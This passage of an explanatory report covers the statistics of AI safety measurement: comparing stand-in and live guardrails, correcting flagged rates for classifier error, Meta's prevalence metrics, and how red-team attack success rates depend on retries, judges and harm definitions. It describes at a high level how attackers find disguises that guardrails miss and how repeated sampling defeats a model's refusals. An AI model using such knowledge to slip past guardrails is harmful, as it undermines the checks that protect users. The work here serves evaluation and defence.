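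With Claude Opus 4.5 as the main model, two controllers met the study's criteria. One was a Gemini model, and the other was a set of rules about wording and layout. Their systems had selectivities of 51.1 and 55.3 percentage points, so the final results made both controllers look effective. Mahato then separated the provider's refusals from the controllers' decisions:

| Stage | Dual-use questions stopped or altered | Harmless questions stopped or altered | Selectivity |
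|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus alone | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | +55.3 |
| With the rules | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | +55.3 |
| With the Gemini controller | 47 of 47 | 23 of 47 | +51.1 |

Claude Opus had refused every dual-use question, so none reached a controller. The rules contributed 0.0 points, and the Gemini controller contributed −4.3 because it affected two more harmless questions. It had not objected to either one. Every readable verdict it gave was "allow", and the study counted unreadable verdicts as interventions.

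The controllers never had a dual-use draft to judge, so this doesn't prove that they were useless. They did have such drafts to judge when the main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose own refusals contributed no selectivity. The controllers added 6.4 and 2.1 points in those runs, but neither system's selectivity was clearly above zero. Mahato separated the controllers' effect from that of the model's own refusals after seeing the results, and the effect may change when a provider updates its model. Still, a team that credited the controllers with 55 points could lose nearly all of that protection by switching providers. Mahato concludes that safeguard tests should cover the whole path from question to answer and record which component acted.

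### Comparing a stand-in with the live guardrail

Stand-ins are still useful. A stub can simulate a timeout on demand, which is difficult with a live service, and a small model makes testing every change affordable. A failure can also be conclusive even when a pass would not be. If the product delivers a message after the stub has flagged it, the code has a fault that would affect any guardrail. Teams can fix many such faults before they pay for a test of the full system.

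To learn about the live guardrail from a stand-in, a team has to run both on the same cases. If the test sets differ, the team can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the guardrails or the prompts, just as Xiao couldn't tell how much of DonkeyRail's drop in AUC came from the change of label.

The shop could draw a new sample of live conversations, add recent attacks, and send every case to both guardrails. The live one should run in a copy of the product with the same policy, threshold, time limit and provider filters. For each case, the team would save both verdicts, both version numbers and the name of the component that blocked the message. It would count errors and timeouts separately. Suppose that the sample includes 100 harmful prompts, with these results:

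| | Live guardrail flags | Live guardrail doesn't flag | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stand-in flags | 82 | 12 | 94 |
| Stand-in doesn't flag | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| All | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The stand-in's recall is 94% and the live guardrail's is 84%. The two guardrails gave the same verdict on 86 prompts, so the difference comes entirely from the other 14. McNemar's test, which Ray and Young both use, checks whether such a split could easily be due to chance. With *b* for the prompts that only the stand-in flagged and *c* for those that only the live guardrail flagged, the statistic is

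(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (12 − 2)² / 14 ≈ 7.1.

If the two guardrails had the same recall, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time. The live guardrail is therefore probably worse, and an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 to 17 percentage points. The team should also read the 12 prompts that only the stand-in flagged. If most of them are in Spanish, for example, the stand-in is an especially poor guide to how well the product protects Spanish-speaking customers.

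Finding no significant difference would not prove that the guardrails are equivalent. If each had caught 5 prompts that the other missed, their recall would be identical in the sample, but the interval for the difference would still run from about −6 to +6 points. Ray compared 22 models with a reference model on 132 items and could not establish that any of them had an AUC within 0.05 of the reference model's. A team should decide beforehand how large a difference it can accept, then test enough cases for the whole interval to fall within that limit. It needs to do the same for harmless prompts.

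Using a stand-in to choose between versions of a product also requires checking that it favours the version that does better in live use. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes this kind of validation for predictions of how changes to chatbots would affect user engagement. The researchers calculated an offline score before users saw each change, then compared it with the result of a later randomised experiment. Among other measures, they counted how often the offline score pointed in the wrong direction. The shop could similarly test several past versions of its product with both guardrails and count how often the stand-in favoured the wrong version.

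If the paired results are close enough, the shop could say, for example, "On a sample of September's prompts, the stand-in's recall was within 5 percentage points of the live guardrail's." That would be a good reason to use the stand-in to screen changes between full tests. The shop would need to repeat the comparison after a change to either guardrail's model, policy or threshold, or when attackers adopt a technique missing from the sample.

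## Estimating the true rate of harm from an imperfect classifier

The share of responses that a guardrail flags can differ greatly from the share that are harmful, but a team that knows the guardrail's false positive and false negative rates can use the flagged share to estimate the harmful share.

### From flags to harm

Suppose the shop runs its guardrail on 10,000 of the assistant's responses without blocking any, and it flags 300. Write *q* for the flagged share, here 3%. As before, *p* is the prevalence of harmful items, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. The flagged responses are the harmful ones the guardrail catches plus the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

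*q* = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

The team knows *q* and wants *p*. Rearranging gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It requires *r* to be greater than *f*, so the guardrail must flag a larger share of harmful responses than of harmless ones.

If the guardrail's recall is 0.85 and its specificity is 0.98, the estimated rate of harm is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.85 − 0.02) = 1.2%, or about 120 of the 10,000 responses. The guardrail would catch 102 of these and also flag 198 harmless responses. If specificity is 0.97, the estimate is zero, because a 3% false-positive rate would produce 300 flags even if no responses were harmful.

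| Recall | Specificity | Estimated share harmful |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.85 | 0.99 | 2.4% |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.97 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.1% |

Changing specificity by one percentage point can double the estimate or reduce it to zero, while changing recall by ten points barely affects it. When harm is rare, nearly all responses are harmless, so a small error in the false-positive rate affects far more responses than a large error in recall. At a specificity of 0.96, the formula gives an impossible rate of −1.2%. Teams usually report such a result as zero, but it may mean that the specificity is wrong.

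### The margin of error

The team has to estimate recall and specificity from responses that people have labelled, called a calibration set. If *n* is the number of responses that only the guardrail has judged, and the calibration set has *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ harmful responses, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* − *f*)².

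The first term in the square brackets is the uncertainty from the test set, and the other two are the uncertainty from the calibration set. The divisor increases all three when the guardrail can barely tell harmful responses from harmless ones.

Suppose the shop's calibration set has 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful responses. The formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 2.3% for the share of harmful responses. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 86% of the variance, and uncertainty about recall accounts for less than 1%. Running the guardrail on a million responses instead of 10,000 would only narrow the interval to about 0.2% to 2.2%.

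*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to language models that grade answers as right or wrong. Its confidence interval uses this variance formula with small adjustments for limited data, such as adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts used to estimate recall and specificity. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the usual interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

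In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge has a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If it marks 30% of answers as correct, the corrected rate is zero, because it would also mark 30% as correct if every answer were wrong. Lee and colleagues say that for this case, with a very large test set, about 200 human labels split equally between right and wrong answers give an interval narrower than 0.1. Their published formula seems to require more labels. With 100 of each kind, it gives an interval from 0 to about 0.13, and narrowing that to a width of 0.1 takes about 360 labels in total.

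An unequal split can narrow the interval without more labels. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of, for example, ten items of each kind, to get rough error rates. They then choose the split so that

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/*q* − 1) × √(*f* / (1 − *r*)).

For the shop, this ratio is about 12 to 1, so about 920 of 1,000 labels should go to harmless responses and 80 to harmful ones. Finding 80 harmful responses by random sampling would require labelling more than 6,000 responses, so many would come from past incidents or attack tests instead. The guardrail's recall on those may differ from its recall on ordinary traffic.

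### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the flagged share without estimating recall or specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the average error on a small labelled set from the average prediction over a larger unlabelled set. For a guardrail, the average error is the share of labelled examples it flags minus the share that people label harmful.

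Suppose the guardrail flags 3% of 100,000 responses. Reviewers label a random sample of 1,000 and find 12 harmful (1.2%), while the guardrail flags 32 of the same 1,000 (3.2%). The guardrail's rate is 2 percentage points too high in the sample, so PPI subtracts 2 points from the 3% for the full set and estimates that 1% of responses are harmful. The reviewers' labels alone would give 1.2%. The PPI estimate is lower because the guardrail flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of the full set.

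A refinement called PPI++ makes only part of that adjustment, set by a weight. With the shop's error rates, the best weight is about 0.34, so the estimate falls from 1.2% to 1.13%. The weight is low because only about a third of flagged responses are harmful, which makes a few extra flags in the sample weak evidence of extra harm.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen whenever the classifier is imperfect, and that PPI++ has a lower variance still. They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot responses, with two language models as judges and labels for a random 10% of the votes. The 90% intervals for PPI++ averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Those for Rogan–Gladen averaged 0.76 to 0.96, which is too wide to be of much use on a scale from 0 to 1.

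Since all these methods need human labels, a team could also ignore the guardrail and count the harmful responses in the labelled sample. The table below compares the options for the shop, using the published variance formulas and assuming 1,000 randomly chosen labelled responses and a very large number of unlabelled ones:

| Method | Approximate 95% margin around 1.2% |
|---|---:|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.1 points |
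| PPI | ±0.9 points |
| Human labels only | ±0.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.6 points |

Rogan–Gladen and plain PPI do worse than ignoring the guardrail. Of every 10,000 responses, only 120 are harmful, but the guardrail misclassifies about 216, so correcting for its errors adds more noise than using its labels removes.

Lee and colleagues give a general condition for when their correction beats human labels alone. If recall and specificity are both 95%, the true rate must be between about 6% and 94%; if both are 99%, it must be between about 1% and 99%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison of chatbots, and none met the condition, though one did on an easier benchmark. Many of the harms that guardrails target are rarer than 1%, so a team that can label a random sample of its own traffic has little reason to use Rogan–Gladen.

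### The dispute over distribution shift

The case for Rogan–Gladen is stronger when the labelled examples come from a different population, such as a test set with far more harmful items than live traffic. Suppose the shop's calibration set is half harmful, while the true rate in live traffic is 1.2% and the guardrail's error rates are the same in both. With enough data, the methods would give these results:

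| Method | What must be the same in both populations | Estimate |
|---|---|---:|
| Rogan–Gladen | Recall and false-positive rate | 1.2% |
| PPI | Flagged share minus harmful share | 9.5% |
| Conditional calibration | Share harmful among flagged and among unflagged items | 15.8% |
| Human labels only | Share harmful | 50% |

PPI fails here because misses outnumber false alarms in the half-harmful set, so it adds 6.5 points to the flagged share when it should subtract 1.8. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for a similar reason. In their simulation, the true rate is 50% in the test set and ranges from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. When the calibration rate is 25% or 75%, PPI is wrong by 10 points, while Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased.

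Fiedler (2026) objects in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change too. An error in the assumed rates distorts a Rogan–Gladen estimate in proportion to 1/(*r* − *f*), where *r* − *f* is Youden's J. For the shop's guardrail, J is 0.83, so a one-point error in the false-positive rate moves the estimate by about 1.2 points. If J were 0.1, the same error would move it by about 10 points.

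Reusing one calibration set can reverse a comparison between two systems. Fiedler had language models judge two models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Correcting both models' results with one model's calibration could make the worse model appear better with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference with an interval. The error rates may differ even if that interval includes zero.

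In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026), an automatic scorer checked responses to six kinds of prompt for unsupported claims. Its overall F1 was 0.92, but its observed false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six kinds. Each kind had only 48 responses, and a statistical test could not rule out equal false-positive rates. After separate Rogan–Gladen corrections, the rates of unsupported claims for two of the prompts differed by 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The reference labels came from a language model, so the study measures disagreement between models rather than error against human judgment.

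PPI can also handle some kinds of shift, using an extension from Angelopoulos and colleagues. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) covers changes in the mix of inputs, and *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) develops a related method for changes in the mix of labels. The choice therefore depends mainly on which labels a team can get. If the team can label a random sample of current traffic, PPI++ is more precise and makes fewer assumptions. If it has only an old or enriched labeled set, Rogan–Gladen is the better choice, provided the team has good reason to believe that the error rates still hold.

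### When attackers change the error rates

In a pure prevalence shift, harmful items become more or less common but otherwise stay the same. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) states this as the assumption that the distribution of scores within each class does not change. Recall and the false-positive rate then stay fixed at any given threshold. The assumption is reasonable for a disease whose symptoms stay the same as it spreads, but much less so for attackers, who can try different wordings and keep those that get past the guardrail.

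Suppose attackers find a disguise that the shop's guardrail detects only 20% of the time, and use it to get another 120 harmful responses per 10,000:

| Responses | Number | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful, familiar kind | 120 | 102 |
| Harmful, disguised | 120 | 24 |
| Harmless | 9,760 | 195 |
| All | 10,000 | 321 |

The true rate doubled to 2.4%, but the flagged share rose only from 3.0% to 3.2%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate using the old recall is 1.5%, so the team would miss most of the increase. If the disguise worked every time, the estimate would hardly change.

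Harmless traffic can cause the opposite error. If a holiday sale brings many unusual but innocent questions about addresses, the false-positive rate might rise from 2% to 3%. The corrected estimate would double from 1.2% to 2.4%, even though the true rate of harm had not changed.

Such changes are realistic because guard models' errors vary so much between datasets. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges that score well in ordinary validation can become unreliable on responses to attacks.

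A team can check its false-positive rate by labelling a few hundred recent harmless responses, although measuring it to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000. Checking recall is harder because the harmful responses the classifier misses are mixed in with the other unflagged responses. At the shop's original rates, about 1 in 540 unflagged responses is harmful, so the team would have to label about 5,400 to find ten misses, which is nearly as much work as measuring harm directly.

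### Sampling what users received

The direct method is to draw a random sample of the responses that reached users, have people label them and report the harmful share. That share reflects the combined effect of the assistant, the guardrail and any other filters, so the team doesn't need to know the guardrail's recall. The method also remains valid when attackers change tactics, as long as the reviewers can recognise the new harm.

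The main drawback is that a precise estimate requires reviewing a very large number of conversations. In the shop's hypothetical review of 20,000 conversations, three disclosures gave a rate of 1.5 per 10,000. Even with a sample that large, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 per 10,000, so its upper end is about 14 times its lower end.

A team can label fewer responses by using guard model scores to choose which ones to label. Suppose that of 100,000 delivered responses, 5,000 scored just below the blocking threshold and 95,000 scored much lower. Reviewers label 1,000 from each group and find 40 harmful responses in the first sample and 2 in the second. Each response in the first sample represents 5 delivered responses, and each one in the second represents 95. The estimated number of harmful responses is therefore 40 × 5 + 2 × 95 = 390, or 0.39% of those delivered. Without these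 weights, the estimated rate would be 42 of 2,000, or 2.1%.

The guard model's mistakes don't bias this estimate, because every response had a known chance of selection and people supplied the labels. However, the mistakes make it less precise. Nearly half of the 390 comes from two low-scoring responses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system of this kind that draws a new weighted sample every day for an online platform. A language model labels the items, and the platform checks its labels against a trusted set.

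### Meta's prevalence and proactive rate

Meta publishes a sample-based estimate of harm on Facebook and Instagram, along with a measure of its own detection. Meta's *prevalence metric* defines prevalence as the estimated number of views of violating content divided by the estimated number of all content views. People label a sample of views, and Meta samples more heavily where it expects certain violations. It publishes a 95% range or, for very rare violations, only an upper limit. The prevalence measure covers the parts of the platforms that account for more than 90% of views, but excludes private messages.

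Meta's *Proactive rate* defines the metric as the share of content Meta acted on that it found before a user reported it. The denominator therefore leaves out posts that neither Meta nor its users caught. If people publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40, having found 39 of them before anyone reported them, the proactive rate is 97.5% even though 96% of the hateful posts are still up.

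The proactive rate can also rise without any improvement in detection. Meta gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If Meta normally acts on a million posts and finds 60% of them before users report them, catching all the spam before anyone reports it would raise the rate to 96%.

The difference between the measures became a public dispute in October 2021, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on leaked Facebook documents. According to Citi Newsroom's summary of the report, an internal assessment from March 2021 estimated that automated systems removed posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of hate-speech views. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that hate speech made up about 0.05% of content views and that the proactive rate was over 97%.

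All three figures could be true. The 97% is a share of the hate speech that Facebook removed, the 3% to 5% is a share of hate-speech views, and the 0.05% is a share of all views. Rosen wrote that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that prevalence was the better measure. He pointed out that Facebook shows some suspected hate speech to fewer people without removing it, which the removal figures don't include. But low prevalence doesn't show that detection is good either, because it could mean that few people post hate speech or see it.

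Some news coverage confused the measures. Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* reported that AI removed more than 97% of content deemed hateful or dangerous. The figure was a share of removals, but this wording presents it as something close to recall, and it is far above the leaked estimate. The shop would make the same mistake if it calculated the share of known disclosures that the guardrail caught before a customer complained and called that the guardrail's recall.

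The proactive rate and prevalence diverged again in 2025, when Meta decided to rely more on user reports for less severe violations. Social Media Today noted a 20% drop in proactive detection of bullying and harassment, and concluded that more users were seeing violations. That is plausible, since someone usually has to see a post before reporting it, but the proactive rate doesn't measure how many more users saw them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said prevalence was largely unchanged for most problem areas. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported small increases in two of them.

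Prevalence depends on the policy, the reviewers and what people see. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argued that the stable figures in 2025 probably did not reflect what was on the platforms, because Meta had changed how it assessed violations such as hate speech. A narrower definition of hate speech would lower its prevalence even if users saw the same posts. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Those changes moved the figure well outside its earlier 95% range, which covers only sampling error.

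Meta said that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence. The flagged-rate formula would then apply to the prevalence labels too. If 0.05% of views are violating and an AI labeller catches all of them but also wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless views, the measured prevalence is about 0.15%, three times the true rate. If people checked every view the AI marked as violating, they would remove those false alarms, but finding the violations it missed would still require human labels on a random sample of the remaining views.

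## What attack tests can show about a deployed system

A random sample of live traffic shows how much harm occurs under the attacks people are making now. If nobody has yet tried to trick the shop's assistant into disclosing an address, even a large sample won't show how easy that would be. Developers therefore attack their own systems first, a practice called red teaming. They usually summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that a judge (a person, rule or model) decides the attackers achieved.

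The result of an attack test is closer to a safety rate than a classifier's recall is, because a model has to produce the harmful response. But the result depends on which goals the testers chose, how many times they tried each one, what the judge counts as success, and which parts of the product were running. Changing any of these can change the result even when the product stays the same.

### One try or many

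Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the attack success rate, despite its name, is the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that succeed. They also point out that studies differ in how many tries they allow for each goal.

A published study compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from 2023. The first attack had a success rate of 0.89 and the second 0.31, and the researchers concluded that the first was more effective. For the first attack, they generated 392 responses to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and the judge checked that one. For the second attack, they generated one response per request. The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 tries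 works, while the 0.31 is the share for which a single try works.

If each try has a chance *h* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *h*)ᵏ.

An attack with a 1% chance of working per try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹²). A rate of 0.89 over 392 tries could therefore come from an attack that almost never works on any one try, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the second attack 392 tries as well, using the versions of each prompt that it produces along the way.

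The effect of more tries also depends on how the successes are spread across goals. Suppose single attack tries succeed 1% of the time against each of two systems. In the first system, every goal has a 1% chance of success on each try. In the second, one goal in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, so more tries make no difference.

| Tries per goal | Every goal has a 1% chance | One goal in 100 always succeeds |
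|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% |

In experiments on two Llama 2 models, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the attack success rate with one try per request stayed at about 20% under most settings. With 49 tries, the rate rose as the settings made the model's choice of words more random. The more random settings made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but they gave a small chance to others that had almost none before. Many of those requests then succeeded within 49 tries.

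Repeating an ordinary request can appear as effective as a sophisticated attack. In another experiment, the researchers sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the model's word choice set to be highly random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study tested 17 attack methods on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The best method reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, if an attack method does no better than plain repetition, its results don't show that the method adds anything.

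These models are old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current models, but the arithmetic applies to any model that can give different answers to the same request.

A single try can also miss a weakness. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) gives an example in which a model refuses when it always picks the most likely next token, although harmful replies make up 28% of the probability across its likely continuations. A test run this way would record only the refusal. If the live product picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, someone who asked five times would have about an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

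An attack test is most useful when it allows as many tries as a real attacker would get. If the shop locks an account after five suspicious requests, the success rate over five tries is more relevant than the rate over 392, unless attackers can easily open new accounts. Either way, readers need to know the number of tries. *Mood Matters* (2026), a study of how sentence structure affects refusals, includes it in the name of its metric, "ASR@10", which counts a goal as achieved if any of ten tries succeeds.

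### Whether the goals are harmful

The 160 requests came from a study in which researchers wrote them to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of them counted as successes on the first try, without any attack. In some categories, including adult content, the figure was between 80% and 94%.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. The adult-content category included a request for tips on using dating apps and a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. For ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. The original study had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure to enforce the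 policy. Many of the successes it counted were probably answers that the policy allowed.

A precise product rule makes such mistakes less likely. Wang, Knight and colleagues, in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that testing against clear product safety specifications should take priority over testing against abstract ethical principles. The shop's rule might be that the assistant must never reveal a customer's address, phone number or order history to anyone else. Under that rule, getting an answer to "What address do you have for me?" is a harmful goal only if the person asking is not that customer, so the test has to specify who is signed in.

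An attack success rate also gives every goal the same weight. Suppose attackers achieve 5 of 100 goals against each of two versions of the assistant, revealing first names in one and home addresses in the other. Both versions have a rate of 5%. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends defining risk as safety engineering does, as severity multiplied by likelihood. This would give the two versions different scores, but the shop would have to decide how much worse it is to reveal an address than a name.

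### How the judge changes the result

An attack success rate is a flagged rate, so a judge's misses and false alarms distort it in the same way that a guardrail's errors distort the guardrail's flagged rate. The distortion often differs between systems, which makes it a bigger problem for comparisons.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, each of which produces a harmful response to half of the attacks. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. For the first system, it labels 90% of the harmful responses and 30% of the harmless ones as harmful, so the reported rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. For the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The second system looks considerably safer, although the true rate and the judge's accuracy are the same for both.

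The researchers cite a study in which two judges often misclassified safe responses from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so with other models. The type of attack can also affect judges' accuracy. Attacks that add garbled text to a request may produce confused answers, which some judges count as successful attacks.

Allowing more tries also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model refuses every request, and the judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as harmful. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the test would report a success rate of 1% with one try per goal, about 10% with ten tries, and about 98% with 392. A model that actually complied on 1% of tries, independently, would produce the same rates with a perfect judge, so the reported rate alone can't distinguish the two cases.

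*Mood Matters* checks its judge, WildGuard, against human labels on 120 responses and reports 91.7% agreement. The judge's false-positive rate can't be worked out from overall agreement, and it matters especially when a test allows ten tries per goal.

Many researchers don't specify what their judge should count as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only 5 of the 76 developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others adopted a definition from earlier work or left the decision to their judge model.

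To see whether this matters, the researchers applied eight judges from those papers to the same responses. They used all 520 requests in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, with two attacks and two Meta models. For one of the attacks, the first author also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the first author counted as successful attacks, so they disagreed on most of the responses that determine the success rate.

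Two of the judges pointed to opposite conclusions about which model was more robust:

| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the author found for Llama 3, mostly requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's service flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the author did not count. A search for refusal phrases identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about weapons. The service received only the responses, and a refusal that mentions a bomb can look harmful out of context.

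After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the difference measured with OpenAI's service was statistically significant, and that difference consists largely of false alarms. Statistical tests check whether a difference could easily be due to chance, not whether the judge is measuring the right thing, so collecting more responses would have made the misleading difference look more certain.

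Some disagreements were about the definition of harm. Asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. A judge that checks only for refusals would count this as a successful attack, but one that checks whether the text could plausibly mislead anyone would not. Wan and colleagues counted instructions for weapons or hacking as harmful even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news as harmful only if it was believable enough to do harm.

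The cut-off can also change the result. One judge rated responses from 1 to 5. Counting every response rated 3 or higher gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only those rated 5 gave 1.3%.

The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point rather than the truth. The labelled responses were in English and came from two fairly old models. The study is good evidence that the choice of judge can reverse a close comparison, but not good evidence of how often that happens in published work.

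### What zero failures prove

Suppose the shop's team makes 520 separate attempts to get another customer's data, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance *h* of success, the chance of 520 failures in a row would be (1 − *h*)⁵²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *h* that makes this chance 5%:

*h* = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.57%.

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 0.57% is about one success in 174 attempts. With no successes in 2,100 attempts, the bound is 0.14%, or about one in 701.

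A rate well below the bound could still matter. If the true rate were 0.1%, a team making 520 attempts would find nothing 59% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the team would need 2,995 attempts. At a true rate of 0.01%, it would need about 30,000.

The bound applies to the success rate as measured by the judge, when each attack is tried once and the attacks resemble those in the test. The rate can be considerably higher if any of these conditions does not hold.

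If the judge misses some successful attacks, the upper bound on the true success rate is higher. The HarmBench classifier detected 27 of the 48 successes (56%) in the hand-labelled set above. If a judge with that recall found no successes in 520 attempts, the upper bound on the true success rate would be about 1%.

Retries raise the bound much more. If every goal had a 0.57% chance of success per try, an attacker who could make 392 independent tries per goal would achieve about 90% of the goals. So even if 520 single tries all fail, a persistent attacker could still usually succeed.

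The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but many test prompts are variations on a few templates. If one variation fails, the others probably will too, so 520 prompts provide less information than 520 unrelated ones. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. By the rule of three, the bound would be roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

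It can even be unclear whether a test result counts prompts or responses. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the share of harmful responses is the most relevant rate for them, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

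### A clean result compared with one failure

Kaur tests the common claim that one failure outweighs any number of passes by comparing two hypotheses about a system. Under the riskier hypothesis, a certain share of attacks succeed, and under the safer one, half as many do. The likelihood ratio shows how much a result should change the odds between them. For example, a result that is three times as likely under the riskier hypothesis triples the odds of that hypothesis.

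The table below converts Kaur's results for 520 independent attempts into changes in the odds:

| Success rate if riskier | Success rate if safer | No successes in 520 | One success in 520 |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 times toward safer | 6.8 times toward safer |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 3.7 times toward safer | 1.8 times toward safer |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 times toward safer | 1.5 times toward riskier |
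| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.03 times toward safer | 1.9 times toward riskier |

If the harm would be common in a risky system, a clean result is strong evidence. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses in the first row were equally likely would put the riskier one at about 7% after a clean result. In the last row, the probability would fall only from 50% to 49%, because 520 attempts would probably find nothing under either hypothesis.

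Kaur concludes that at a 1% rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence, in bits, as a single successful attack. This is correct, but it doesn't mean that a clean result outweighs contrary evidence. In the first row, even one successful attack supports the safer hypothesis, because the riskier one predicts about five. The two results support opposite hypotheses, with the clean one stronger, only when the riskier rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range, a single successful attack is the stronger evidence.

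The amount of evidence a team needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. A clean result would have to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 attempts if the rate under the riskier hypothesis is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Better attackers can reduce these numbers. Suppose a skilled red team would break into 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails, the odds shift toward safety by a factor of 9, the same shift as from about 4,400 fixed prompts when the riskier rate is 0.1%. But if the team would break into 90% of both kinds of system, its failure would not change the odds. The attack success rate on unsafe systems is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone can't show whether a team's failure is evidence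 of safety.

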